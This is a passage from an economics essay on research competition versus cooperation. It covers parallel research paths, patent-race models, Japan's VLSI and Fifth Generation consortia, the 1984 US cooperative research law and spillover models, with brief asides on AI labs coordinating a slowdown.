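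In that model, a merger reduces both variety and duplication. If each team in the example costs 11, the two rivals run both approaches, because the unusual one earns its owner 11.4. A merged firm would close the unusual one, because it adds only 10.5 to what the firm already expects from the popular approach. The other 0.9 came from cases in which both approaches worked and the rivals shared the market. A merged firm gains nothing from a second success, because it already has the discovery.

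When there are many firms, entry can crowd some lines of research. In *On the Direction of Innovation*, each newcomer to a line lowers the returns of everybody already working on it and ignores that loss. The loss is larger on some lines than on others, so competition can put too many researchers on some and too few on others.

It is much harder to find out whether real firms' projects are too alike. Simultaneous discoveries, such as the two encryption proofs of July 2026, are easy to notice, but Dasgupta and Maskin point out that even an ideal set of projects would sometimes produce them. Historians also rarely record failures, so they miss most of the duplicated ones.

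### Evidence from programming contests

The arithmetic of parallel paths treats each team's chance of success as fixed. In a competition, however, adding entrants lowers each one's chance of winning and so its incentive to try. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, measured both this effect and the benefit of more parallel attempts, using data from TopCoder, a company that runs programming competitions.

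TopCoder split its entrants into groups of up to 20 and gave every group the same three problems and 75 minutes to solve them. The groups varied in size, mostly between 15 and 20, partly because some registrants never appeared. Boudreau and colleagues could therefore compare groups of different sizes working on the same problem, adjusting for members' skill. Their data had 9,661 observations covering 645 problems.

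Each extra competitor lowered a group's average score by about 4.6 points, from a typical level of 283. The best score fell by only 0.9 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, because the extra attempt at the problem roughly made up for everyone's weaker effort.

The effect of adding competitors depended on the kind of problem. About half of the problems belonged to a single field, such as geometry, and usually had a standard solution method. Each extra competitor lowered the best score on these problems by about 5.5 points. The best score rose by about 2.2 points per extra competitor on problems that combined several fields, where the right approach was less obvious. More attempts helped when people didn't know how to solve the problem, as one would expect from Nelson's argument.

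The gain of 2.2 points is less than 1 percent of a typical winning score, but it comes from adding one competitor to a group of about sixteen. In the arithmetic above, the second and third paths bring most of the benefit, and the TopCoder data provide little evidence about those. An extra contestant may also use the same method as another, so the number of contestants can overstate the number of independent paths.

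The effect on effort may also differ elsewhere. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrects an earlier theory in which everyone makes less effort as a contest grows, and shows that some highly skilled people may work harder because they expect to have to beat a better rival. But at TopCoder, scores near the top of the distribution fell the most, though Boudreau and colleagues caution that the scoring system may have contributed.

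### One manager or several rivals

A central manager can assign teams to different research paths, while rivals end up on different paths only by luck or by guessing what the others will do. Scherer simulated the role of luck by throwing darts at a board with 100 possible payoffs. In 100 random throws, about 36 hit a payoff that an earlier throw had already hit, and a manager assigning the throws would have avoided all of these repeats.

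The manager can also tell every team what has failed. In Akcigit and Liu's *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (2013), firms conceal dead ends because they benefit when competitors waste time on them. Teams that share an employer have much less reason to hide failures, and the employer can move their staff to a more promising path, as Oppenheimer did in 1944.

Scherer warns that a single organisation running parallel paths may favour certain broad technical approaches, so that its supposedly separate trials are correlated. The Manhattan Project dropped centrifuges in November 1942, although they had been among the leading candidates in late 1941 and later became the preferred method of poorer countries seeking a bomb. The decision may still have been right, since centrifuges might not have been ready by 1945.

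Thermal diffusion is stronger evidence. The project's leaders had rejected it, and they could revive it quickly in 1944 only because the navy had been paying for Abelson's work. If the government had pooled all its atomic research from the start and rejected thermal diffusion everywhere, it would have had no working plant to copy.

Ellerman (2003), in *Parallel Experimentation and Evolutionary Analogies*, suggests that one reason organisations settle on an approach too early is that paying for several means admitting their experts don't know which is best. This can make both the experts and the organisation look incompetent. Ellerman recommends an arrangement that the biologist Sewall Wright saw among animal breeders, who kept their animals in small, separate herds so that each herd could develop differently. They crossed the best animals into the other herds only from time to time; constant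 crossing would have made the herds alike.

For research, this means teams should share their successes but not every half-formed idea. Mandler (2011) supports holding back half-formed ideas with a model in which scientists prefer slight variations on existing work to new lines of research that would eventually be worth more. Less communication among them can reduce this problem. A joint laboratory that pools all its results immediately may therefore end some duplication but also lose some variety, and a single AI project would face the same risk.

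Groves could keep several expensive research paths open because the government feared a German bomb and cared more about saving time than money. Firms that form a joint venture to save on research care more about saving money, and a second path is one of the first things they can cut.

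## Models of the research race, 1979 to 1987

Rivals choose how hard to work as well as which research path to take. Between 1979 and 1987, economists modeled how much effort firms put into research when only the first to succeed gets paid. Their models are the main theoretical reason to expect firms that set research budgets together to move more slowly than firms that race.

### Paying for a chance of discovery

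In the standard model, several firms seek the same discovery. The first to make it wins a prize V, such as the profits from a patent, and the rest get nothing. A firm's research spending buys it a hazard rate, which is its chance of success per unit of time given that it has not succeeded yet. A firm with a hazard rate of 0.7 a year has about a 50 percent chance of succeeding within a year, and working alone it would take 1/0.7 years on average, or about 17 months. When firms work independently, their hazard rates add up, so two such firms would cut the average wait for the first success to about 9 months.

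A higher hazard rate costs more, and the models differ on when firms pay. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979), a firm pays a lump sum at the start and gets none of it back if a rival wins the next day. *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980) also has firms pay up front. *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changes Loury's model so that each firm pays a running cost until one of them succeeds.

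### Why joint owners take their time

Suppose two firms compete for a prize of $100 million, and both discount the future at 10 percent a year. As in Lee and Wilde's model, they pay as they go. A hazard rate of s costs V × s²/2 a year, so doubling the rate quadruples the bill. If the rival's hazard rate is q and the discount rate is r, a firm's expected profit is

Π = (Vs − Vs²/2) / (r + s + q).

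The numerator is the firm's expected gain per year while the race lasts. Dividing it by r alone would give the present value of receiving that amount forever. The denominator also includes s and q because either firm may end the race at any moment.

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives the firm's best choice:

Vs = V − Π.

The left side is the cost of a slightly higher hazard rate. The right side is the firm's gain from winning, the prize minus Π, where Π is the value of the place in the race that the firm gives up when it wins. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, derives this condition for any number of firms. When both firms choose the same hazard rate s, the condition becomes 1.5s² − 0.9s − 0.1 = 0, so s is about 0.70. Each firm spends about $24 million a year and expects a profit of $30.4 million, and the discovery takes 0.72 years on average.

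Now suppose that the firms coordinate their spending, keeping both laboratories open but choosing the two hazard rates to maximise joint profit. That profit is

W = (Vs + Vq − Vs²/2 − Vq²/2) / (r + s + q),

and the best choice satisfies

Vs = V − W.

The only change is that W, the value of both firms' places in the race, replaces Π. With equal rates, the condition becomes s² + 0.1s − 0.1 = 0, which gives s of about 0.27. Each laboratory spends less than $4 million a year and the average wait grows to 1.85 years, but joint profit rises from $60.8 million to $73 million.

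The racing firms work harder because each ignores the loss its success causes the other. A racing firm gains $69.6 million by winning, but $30.4 million of that is its rival's loss. Economists call this business stealing, and it can make small gains in speed extremely valuable to a firm. If one firm were certain to make the discovery next week, making it today would be worth nearly $100 million to its rival, but joint owners would gain only a week's interest on the prize, less than $200,000.

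Joint owners in this model hurry only because they are impatient. If the discount rate fell to almost nothing, the racing firms would slow only slightly, to a hazard rate of 0.67 each, while joint owners would do almost no research. At a discount rate of 50 percent, the gap would be much smaller, with joint owners choosing a hazard rate of 0.50 and racing firms 0.77.

### Adding more firms

The same equations show what happens with more laboratories.

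| Laboratories | Racing: hazard rate each | Racing: average wait | Joint choice: hazard rate each | Joint choice: average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 2.8 years | 0.36 | 2.8 years |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.72 years | 0.27 | 1.85 years |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.41 years | 0.23 | 1.5 years |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.22 years | 0.18 | 1.1 years |

Each firm in a race works harder as the number of rivals grows, whereas joint owners with more laboratories spread the work among them and run each one less intensively. If two rivals merged and then closed one laboratory, the average wait for the innovation would rise by about two years. Just over half of that increase would come from ending the rivalry, and the rest from closing the laboratory.

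Loury had found the opposite, that each firm invests less as rivals join. Suppose the firms in the example paid V × s²/2 once, at the start, instead of every year. Adding a third firm would then lower each firm's hazard rate from 0.50 to 0.46. The discovery would still come sooner, after 0.72 years on average instead of 1.0, because more firms would be trying.

*A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) explains why the effect of another rival depends on when a firm pays for its research. Another rival always reduces the firm's chance of winning. A firm that has paid up front saves nothing when the race ends early, so the prospect of another rival makes it invest less. A firm that pays as it goes also expects to stop paying sooner, so it can afford to spend at a higher rate. Reinganum thought paying as you go was the more realistic assumption, since firms can and would stop spending once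 a rival had won.

Vickers warns that the two results compare different things, a lump sum and a rate of spending. In the pay-as-you-go example, a third firm makes every firm spend faster, yet each firm's expected total spending falls from $17.4 million to $13.5 million because the race is much shorter. Real laboratories have both kinds of cost, since they buy equipment in advance and pay researchers until the work is done. When Vickers modeled both together, adding a rival could raise or lower a firm's spending.

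The timing of costs does not change the main result, however. With payment up front, two racing firms choose hazard rates of 0.50 and joint owners choose 0.26. Loury concluded that each racing firm invests more than is best for society if the prize equals the discovery's full value, and that too many firms enter. Lee and Wilde did not overturn either conclusion.

The pay-as-you-go example shows the waste from entry if opening a laboratory costs $15 million. Three firms would enter, because each would expect $19.1 million before paying that cost, while a fourth would make a loss. The three firms' combined profit would be about $12 million. A single owner would open one laboratory and expect $49 million, but would take 2.8 years on average instead of 0.41.

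Dasgupta and Stiglitz were more cautious about whether free entry produces too many laboratories. They compared a market that firms can enter freely with a planner who chooses both the number of laboratories and the effort at each. According to Vickers, the answer is ambiguous in their model. They found that competition in research speeds innovation, possibly beyond what is best for society, while competition in selling existing products slows it. They also found that firms may take too little risk.

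### When a race is not too fast

All these results assume that the winner takes the whole prize. Reinganum also studied races in which the losers can imitate the discovery and collect a smaller prize. In these races, firms put in less effort the more an imitator earns, and adding rivals may speed or delay the discovery.

In the two-firm example, if the winner gets $80 million and the loser $20 million, each firm's hazard rate falls from 0.70 to 0.45. Once the loser's share exceeds about $36 million, the competing firms do research more slowly than joint owners would, because each is tempted to let the other do the work. The standard race model also has no spillovers during the research itself. Later models of joint ventures added them.

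Another assumption is that V stays fixed however the firms behave. But partners in research may compete less fiercely when they sell the product, which would raise V and give them more reason to hurry. Winning one race may also help a firm win the next. Vickers modelled a series of races and found that intense competition for customers can let one firm become steadily more dominant, while milder competition can lead to frequent changes of leader.

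As Nelson and Arrow warned, the prize may also be much smaller than the discovery's value to society. If the discovery in the example is worth $200 million to society but only $100 million to the winner, the socially best hazard rate for each of the two laboratories is 0.40, which gives an average wait of 1.25 years. The laboratories would exceed that rate if they raced and fall short of it if they chose their rates together.

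Racing becomes better than joint ownership once the discovery is worth more to society than about 2.4 times the prize. At about 5.5 times, the race goes at the right pace, and beyond that even racing firms are too slow. Sah and Stiglitz, in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, built a different model in which firms always do too little research and adding firms doesn't change the amount. So even if joint owners would slow down, society would not necessarily benefit.

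A joint venture does not always slow research if some competitors stay outside it. Vickers considered several established firms facing a possible newcomer. If one of them wins a minor patent, it keeps the newcomer out and they all benefit, so each would prefer that another paid for the research. A joint venture solves this problem and can make entry less likely. If the patent is major, the established firms also have a strong reason to race one another. A joint venture removes that reason and may make it easier for the newcomer to win.

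### Ahead, behind and level

Vickers argues that the models of Loury, Dasgupta and Stiglitz, and Lee and Wilde are not really models of races, because no firm in them is ever ahead. In these models, a laboratory that has searched for ten years is no more likely to succeed tomorrow than one that started today and spends the same amount. In practice, firms build up knowledge and watch each other's progress.

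Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), studied races in which past research gives a firm an advantage. In their simplest model, all firms do research at the same pace, a firm's chance of success grows with experience, and the prize is too small to support two firms for the whole race. The firm with more experience will be the first to reach the point where staying in is profitable whatever its rival does. The rival foresees this and never starts, even if the other firm's head start is tiny.

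Competition returns if the follower can overtake the leader. In another of their models, firms see each other's progress only after a delay. Suppose the prize is again $100 million and two firms each need four more steps to win it. In each period a firm can take one step for $5 million or two for $20 million, and it learns what its rival did only when the period ends. Both firms take two steps at a time. They finish together after two periods, having spent $80 million between them, and each has an even chance of the prize.

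If one firm is instead two steps behind, it drops out at once. Even if it gained a step in the first period, it would still be behind, and in this model a firm that is behind can't expect to recover its costs. The leader then takes the cheap single steps and finishes after four periods for $20 million. A follower only one step behind sometimes sprints and sometimes gives up, so the leader still faces some competition. The shorter the delay before firms see each other's progress, the smaller the lead needed to make the follower drop out.

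*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) models a race in which two firms take turns to move and chance plays no role. A firm that values the prize more, or does research more efficiently, can make a rival give up even if that rival is nearer the finish. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

Vickers describes a variant in which an established firm gains nothing from the new patent and only wants to keep a newcomer from getting it. The established firm can deter the newcomer by being ready to respond, and then neither firm does any research.

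Followers are slower to quit when progress is random. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) modeled a race with random progress and rivals who react to each other. They found that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that effort rises as the gap narrows. In a related model in Vickers's thesis, a firm wins by getting a set number of stages ahead. Both firms cut their effort sharply once one takes the lead, but neither stops until the contest is over.

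None of these races can end in a disaster that ruins every competitor. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) added that possibility. Even without it, the dynamic models imply that sharing results can make a race faster. If the leader in the step example had to give its rival two steps' worth of results, the firms would be level again. Both would sprint, and the discovery would arrive after two periods instead of four. The leader would never agree to this, because its expected profit would fall from $80 million to $10 million. If the firms also set their budgets together, they would have no reason to sprint.

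## Japan's chip consortium and the American law of 1984

Firms that are behind in a race can share results with each other to catch up, while the leader has little reason to share with them. Five Japanese electronics companies worked together in this way from 1976 to 1980 to catch up with IBM. IBM was rumoured to be planning a new line of computers by 1980 that would use very large scale integrated (VLSI) circuits, chips that pack far more components onto a piece of silicon. The Japanese companies' VLSI project became the most famous research consortium of its time, and governments in America and Europe soon tried to copy it.

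### How five rivals shared a laboratory

Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba joined the consortium to get the subsidy, though none of them wanted a joint laboratory. *From Imitation to Innovation* (Sakakibara, 1983) traces the idea to Japan's ruling party, one of whose leaders complained that the country had too many computer makers to cope with IBM. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) supported the project but had expected the firms to resist.

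The project spent about 70 billion yen ($288 million) in four years, including 30 billion in interest-free government loans that the firms were to repay. Mariko Sakakibara's *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan* gives a larger total of 130 billion yen between 1975 and 1985, with 22 percent from the government. Public money is about 30 billion yen in both counts, so the difference is nearly all private spending.

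About 100 researchers, most of them on loan from the five firms, worked in the joint laboratory, a wing of NEC's research centre in Kawasaki. They studied problems that every member shared, such as how to draw finer circuits and grow purer silicon crystals. Two other laboratories did the applied work, one for Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi and the other for NEC and Toshiba. These laboratories were spread across the companies' own sites and exchanged little information.

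The firms spent half a year arguing over where to put the joint laboratory and about a year arguing over what it should study. Its manager, Yasuo Tarui, picked the researchers himself and mixed staff from different companies in each team. The project's managing director, Masato Nebashi, went drinking with them as often as he could, which one participant called "management by whisky".

The joint laboratory pursued more than one approach. Three of its six teams, each led by someone from a different company, worked on drawing finer circuits, and the project produced three kinds of electron-beam equipment. Chip factories kept using the usual method, printing circuits with light, although the project had judged that it would not work at the smallest sizes. Electron beams were used mainly to make the stencils for this printing.

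By 1980 the project had filed more than 1,000 patent applications, about half of them from the joint laboratory. Only 16 percent were joint inventions by people from different companies. About fifty suppliers, including Canon and Olympus, had built experimental machines for the laboratory. Foreign firms' share of the Japanese market for chipmaking equipment fell from 70–80 percent in the project's first years to about 50 percent in 1980. Tarui, who was not a neutral judge, said that Japan had caught up with IBM and passed it in electron-beam technology.

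### Did cooperation cause Japan's rise?

Japanese chipmakers overtook American ones in worldwide sales in 1986 and had about half the world market by 1988. Their rise began too early for the VLSI project to deserve as much credit as many people gave it. By the end of 1979 Japanese firms already had about 40 percent of the market for 16K memory chips, a product that owed little to the project. American chipmakers had cut investment during the 1975 recession and could not meet demand when it recovered. Japanese chips were also more reliable, as Hewlett-Packard reported in 1980 after testing both.

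The effect of cooperation is also hard to separate from the effect of money. Kiyonori Sakakibara estimated that the project's annual budget was two or three times what the five firms could have spent on chip research themselves. Subsidizing each firm separately might have achieved much of the same progress. But the budget was not large by American standards. The head of Texas Instruments said that his company could spend that much alone and did, and Bell Laboratories reportedly had 1,500 people working on VLSI. If Japan caught up with fewer researchers, cooperation may have helped it avoid duplicating some work.

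Followers also have an easier job. The five firms knew what they had to match and by when, and by the mid-1970s plenty of ideas for making VLSI chips already existed. The joint laboratory mostly had to test them systematically, and a large group can easily divide that work.

Another explanation was that Japanese industry had a better structure. Many American writers in the 1980s wanted American chipmakers to imitate the *keiretsu*, Japan's families of linked companies, and in 1989 a commission at MIT called the American industry "too fragmented". Langlois and Steinmueller (1999) disagreed. American firms regained the lead in world sales in 1993 without merging into Japanese-style groups, helped by demand for the microprocessors in personal computers. Japanese firms had earlier had similar luck, when their consumer electronics businesses needed large numbers of cheap, reliable chips.

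When Japan's chip industry slumped in the 1990s, the government launched many projects modelled on its first consortium, as Fujimura (2009) recounts in *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*. They did not restore the industry, whose world share had fallen to about a tenth by 2019. Chuma and Hashimoto (2008) blame organisational problems for the decline of Japanese memory-chip makers, which struggled as technology and markets became more complex. The later projects may have done some good, since governments tend to set up consortia when an industry is already in trouble, but a joint laboratory was clearly not enough to keep Japan ahead.

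The project's most likely contribution was to Japan's equipment makers, since imports fell while they were building machines for it. The project probably helped Japanese firms catch up somewhat sooner, but they were gaining ground anyway.

### The Fifth Generation project

MITI's next famous consortium was an institute called ICOT, set up in 1982 to develop computers that could reason, known as the Fifth Generation. It had no rival's product to aim at. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* explains that it adopted logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. ICOT built several machines, some that did one step at a time and others that did many at once, but it designed them all to run logic programs. They would therefore all suffer if logic programming was a poor foundation for intelligent machines.

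| | VLSI project | Fifth Generation project |
|---|---|---|
| Main period | 1976–1980 | 1982–1992 |
| Cost | 70 billion yen | 54 billion yen |
| Researchers in the central laboratory | About 100 | About 100 |
| Aim | Match IBM's expected chips | Build a new kind of computer |
| Main approach | Several ways of making finer circuits | Logic programming |

*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) is the source for the Fifth Generation's cost and staff figures. By the end of the project, ICOT had built a parallel machine that could make about 100 million logical inferences a second, along with new programming languages and trial applications in fields such as legal reasoning. One outside expert ranked its work among the best in the world (*FGCS Project Evaluation Report*). Another praised it for showing that logic could guide the design of machines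 and software together (Bibel, 1992, *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*).

Critics complained that nobody could sell the results. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that the project was meant to do basic research for the whole world, not to make Japanese industry more competitive. This defence is reasonable, but few researchers elsewhere built on the work. Ordinary processors improved so quickly that special machines for logic lost their advantage, and the most successful AI later came from neural networks, which learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. According to Treleaven's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, the main effect outside Japan was on how governments organised research. Britain's Alvey programme and Europe's ESPRIT, both launched in 1984, were responses to the Japanese project.

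### What membership did for firms

Judging whether consortia usually work requires evidence from more than two famous projects. Mariko Sakakibara counted 237 consortia that the Japanese government sponsored between 1959 and 1992, involving 1,171 companies. She and the economist Lee Branstetter used these records to study whether members did more research and got more from it.

Branstetter and Sakakibara (1998), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, compared firms' research spending and American patents from 1983 to 1989 with the number of consortia each firm belonged to. Each additional consortium was associated with 1.4 to 1.9 percent more research spending, but this could mean that firms with big research budgets join more consortia. When they compared each firm only with itself in other years, the difference fell to less than 0.1 percent, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out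 a change of about 1 percent in either direction. Membership therefore had little visible effect on research budgets, and there is no sign that firms used it to make large cuts.

The effect on patents was clearer. Each additional consortium a firm joined was associated with about 2 to 5 percent more patents from the same research budget, and the estimate was still about 2.3 percent when each firm was compared with itself over time. Mariko Sakakibara's later summary of the study puts the gain at 4 to 8 percent. In the working-paper version, Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997) also found evidence that part of the gain came from members learning more from each other's research.

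A firm's total patent count is an imprecise measure of a consortium's effect, because the consortium may concern only a small part of the firm's business. Branstetter and Sakakibara's *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002) therefore counted patents only in the technologies that each consortium targeted. It covered about 145 consortia formed between 1980 and 1992, and compared members before, during and after each project with other research-intensive firms that had not joined. Nonmembers' patents also rose after a consortium began, either because the government had picked promising fields or because the results leaked. Members' patents rose more, but the difference was only about 5 percent in the strictest comparison.

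Members' advantage shrank between the fourth and eighth years, when many consortia were ending, and then grew again. Until 1990 many patents from joint research belonged to the consortium, so Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that firms waited until it ended to patent the useful ideas themselves. Firms also told them that when a joint technology looked profitable, they often ran their own parallel programme. Consortia therefore left some research duplicated, especially on the projects that mattered most to their members.

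Some consortia worked much better than others. Branstetter and Sakakibara scored each consortium on how similar its members' technologies were, from 0 for firms that patented in entirely different fields to 1 for firms with the same mix of patents. The average score was 0.47. In one of their estimates, members' patents grew about 14 percent more in a consortium that scored one standard deviation (0.21) higher. This fits the theory that firms gain most from sharing when they can understand and use each other's results.

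In the same estimate, competition between members for customers was associated with slower growth in patents, about 8 percent less for each standard deviation of overlap in their product markets, but this result disappeared in stricter tests. The effect of basic research was larger and more consistent. Patents grew about a third more in consortia that managers rated one standard deviation more focused on basic research. However, only 53 consortia had such ratings, and managers may have remembered successful projects differently from failures.

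Larger budgets and central control made hardly any difference to patents. This counts against Kiyonori Sakakibara's view that the joint laboratory was the most important reason for the VLSI project's success. In 398 survey responses that Mariko Sakakibara collected, managers mentioned gains such as training researchers but did not consider consortia critical to their firms' competitive position. She also found no clear link between consortia and the competitiveness of an industry.

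Consortia may have been particularly useful in Japan because researchers at large companies rarely changed employers. In the United States, engineers carried ideas between firms when they changed jobs, and firms had closer ties to universities. Even so, *Measuring the Impact of ATP-Funded Research Consortia on Research Productivity* (Sakakibara and Branstetter, 2002) found that joining one more government-funded consortium was associated with nearly 8 percent more patents for American firms. Sakakibara and Branstetter had little data on small companies and could not be sure that membership caused the increase.

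### The American response

American companies and politicians reacted long before these studies appeared. Chipmakers first complained that the VLSI project was unfair because its patents were closed to foreigners, and in January 1980 MITI promised to license the patents to American firms. Other executives formed their own consortium. In 1982 William Norris, head of the computer maker Control Data, led about a dozen companies in founding the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), which settled in Austin, Texas. Bobby Ray Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency, ran it.

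Unlike the VLSI project, MCC began without government loans. Its members paid for it, chose which research programmes to fund, and got early rights to the results of those programmes. IBM did not join. MCC also differed in hiring many of its researchers from outside, which made it less dependent on rivals lending their best people but left it with fewer staff who could carry results back to a member's factory. Its best-known project was Cyc, an attempt to write down common-sense knowledge as millions of rules. MCC never had the effect on the American computer industry that people had hoped for, and its members voted to close it in 2000.

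When MCC started, its members risked private antitrust lawsuits. Joint research was not illegal in itself, but American antitrust law lets private parties sue competitors who restrict competition and collect three times their losses. The Justice Department had said it did not plan to challenge MCC, but a customer or an excluded rival could still sue. Congress responded with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984.

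The Act told courts to weigh the benefits and harms of a joint research venture, including its effects on competition in research, instead of treating it as automatically illegal. It also limited private damages for ventures that notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing their agreement. If such a venture illegally costs its customers $10 million, they can recover $10 million plus interest and legal costs, instead of the $30 million they could otherwise have claimed. The notice must name the members and describe the venture's aims, and the government publishes a version of it.

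The government can still sue a venture that has filed a notice, courts can still stop it, and the limit on damages covers only conduct that the notice describes. The Act does not protect members who divide up customers or exchange information about prices, costs or sales that the research does not reasonably require. It also generally does not protect agreements to restrict each other's separate research, which matters for AI labs considering a joint slowdown.

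Many ventures registered under the Act, and the publicly funded SEMATECH followed in 1987. Congress extended the law to joint production in 1993, but production qualifies for the limit on damages only if the venture's main factories are in the United States and the companies that control it meet nationality conditions. In 2004 Congress extended the law to technical standards organisations, but not to the companies that take part in their work.

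## Theory of cooperative research with spillovers, 1986 to 1992

When Congress eased antitrust law for joint research in 1984, economists had no settled theory of when such research would speed innovation. In the standard race models, firms that set their budgets together usually slowed their research, but those models had no spillovers during the research. Between 1986 and 1992, several economists added spillovers and found that cooperation can increase or reduce research, depending on how much knowledge leaks between rivals and on whether the partners share results, set budgets together, or both.

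D'Aspremont and Jacquemin published the best-known version in 1988. It has only two firms and leaves out a great deal, but a little calculus is enough to solve it.

### Solving the model

Two firms make an identical product, and when they sell Q units between them the price is a − bQ. Each starts with a production cost of A per unit. If firm 1's research yields a result x₁ and firm 2's yields x₂, firm 1's unit cost falls to

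c₁ = A − x₁ − βx₂,

and firm 2's falls to A − x₂ − βx₁. A result of size x costs γx²/2, so a cost cut twice as deep is four times as expensive. The firms choose their research first. They then see each other's costs and compete by choosing how much to produce.

Suppose that a = 200, A = 100, b = 1 and γ = 2, so a result of x costs x² dollars. Suppose also that a fifth of each result leaks (β = 0.2).

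The output stage comes first in the calculation, because firms look ahead to it when they plan their research. Firm 1 earns (a − bq₁ − bq₂ − c₁)q₁ from production. Setting the derivative to zero for each firm and solving the two equations gives

q₁ = (a − 2c₁ + c₂) / 3b,

and a profit of bq₁² before research costs. In the example, a firm that cuts its own unit cost by $3 sells two more units, and its rival sells one fewer. Writing the costs in terms of research gives

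q₁ = [a − A + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3b.

A competing firm does more research until the last unit adds only as much to its profit as it costs, which means that 2(2 − β)q₁/3 = γx₁. Since the firms are alike, they choose the same amount:

x = (2 − β)(a − A) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)].

Firms that coordinate their spending also count what each unit of research does to the other's profit, which is 2(2β − 1)q/3. Adding this term replaces 2 − β with 1 + β:

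x = (1 + β)(a − A) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²].

In the example, each competing firm's own research lowers its unit cost by 26.3, and spillovers from its rival lower it by another 5.3, for a total of 31.6. When the firms coordinate their research spending, each firm's own research contributes only 15.9, and the total reduction is 19.0.

### Why the threshold is one half

One firm's research helps its rival through whatever leaks, but hurts it by lowering the first firm's costs. If firm 1 cuts its cost by $3 and 20 percent of the reduction leaks to firm 2, firm 2's cost falls by 60 cents. Firm 2 loses one unit of sales to its stronger competitor and regains 0.4 of a unit through its own lower cost, so it ends up worse off. The two effects cancel if half of the reduction leaks, and firm 2 gains if more than half does.

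When firms compete and β, the share of research that leaks to a rival, is 0.2, the last unit of research costs a firm $52.6, earns it $52.6 and takes $17.5 from its rival. Partners maximizing joint profit will not pay for that unit. The same business stealing drives the race models. When β is above 0.5, the last unit instead benefits the rival, and a competing firm ignores that gain. Firms that choose research jointly therefore do more of it than competing firms when β is above 0.5 and less when β is below 0.5.

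| Share of results that leaks (β) | Fall in unit cost, competing | Fall in unit cost, coordinated spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 31.6 | 19.0 |
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 0.8 | 31.6 | 56.3 |
| 1.0 | 28.6 | 80.0 |

The values in the competing firms' column hardly change as leakage rises, because each firm does less research but receives more of its rival's, and the two effects nearly offset each other.

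When β is 0.2, a planner who treated both firms alike and maximized the combined benefit to firms and buyers would cut costs by 56.3. Even the competing firms cut them by much less. Competition never produces too much research in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, though it often does in a race for a single prize. One reason is that both firms' results are useful in the model, regardless of who finishes first.

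### Sharing results, setting budgets, or both

The threshold applies to firms whose results leak equally with and without an agreement, but a venture usually changes how much leaks. In a 1990 correction to their article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin wrote that spillovers are higher among partners than among rivals, and could reach 1 if the partners used integrated laboratories. There are therefore four cases, depending on whether the firms share results fully and whether they coordinate their spending.

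| | Research by each firm | Fall in each firm's unit cost | Spending by both firms | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete (β = 0.2) | 26.3 | 31.6 | $1,385 | $112 | $1,231 |
| Coordinate spending only (β = 0.2) | 15.9 | 19.0 | $504 | $121 | $1,323 |
| Share results only (β = 1) | 14.3 | 28.6 | $408 | $114 | $1,633 |
| Do both (β = 1) | 40.0 | 80.0 | $3,200 | $80 | $2,000 |

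Firms that only share results free ride. Each cuts its research by almost half, because the last unit costs the firm $28.6 and earns it $28.6, and the firm does not count the $28.6 that the unit earns its rival. Their technology declines much less than their spending because each firm can use both firms' results. Firms that only coordinate their spending no longer do research to take each other's customers, and they have no shared results to make research more useful. Firms that do both count the partner's gain, which is as large as their own, so they spend more than twice as much on research as competitors would.

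Partners who coordinate their spending can share only part of their research and still cut their costs by as much as they would under competition. The venture has to raise β, the spillover between them, from 0.2 to about 0.47. With any further sharing, their costs fall by more than under competition.

But the profit column shows that partners who can't or won't share results still gain by setting budgets together, even though buyers then pay about $8 more per unit than under competition. So the fact that firms want an agreement is not evidence that it will speed up research.

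Rivals can also trade results after the research. If the competing firms unexpectedly swapped everything they had found, each one's cost reduction would rise from 31.6 to 52.6 and its profit to $1,896. But if they expected a free swap, they would do less research beforehand and end up in the third row. Charging for results would protect the incentive to do research. Katz and Ordover (1990), in *R&D Cooperation and Competition*, argue that economists give joint ventures too much credit when they assume that firms would otherwise share nothing. However, licences work poorly for secrets, because a buyer wants to see the information before paying and can't give it back afterwards. An agreement made in advance avoids that problem.

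### Paying part of each other's bills

Two years before d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's article, Katz's *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development* (1986) examined research agreements in more detail. In Katz's model, firms decide whether to join an agreement, then agree on how to share costs and results, then do their research, and finally compete for customers. Each member still chooses its own research, but the agreement influences that choice by setting how much of the cost the other members will pay.

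With full sharing of results and an equal split of costs, this works as well as setting budgets jointly. In the example, a firm deciding alone gets half of the joint benefit from each unit of research and pays half of the cost. It therefore picks 40, the amount the partners would have chosen together.

The same device can slow research. The firms could reach the second row of the table by agreeing that each pays the other firm 50 cents for every dollar it spends on its own research. Katz noted that firms could use such a rule to control the amount of research even without spillovers.

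Katz also showed that a royalty-free cross-licence, in which firms share results but not costs, reduces innovation however many firms sign it. The aircraft patent pool of 1917 was close to such an agreement, although its arbitrators could award payment for an exceptional invention.

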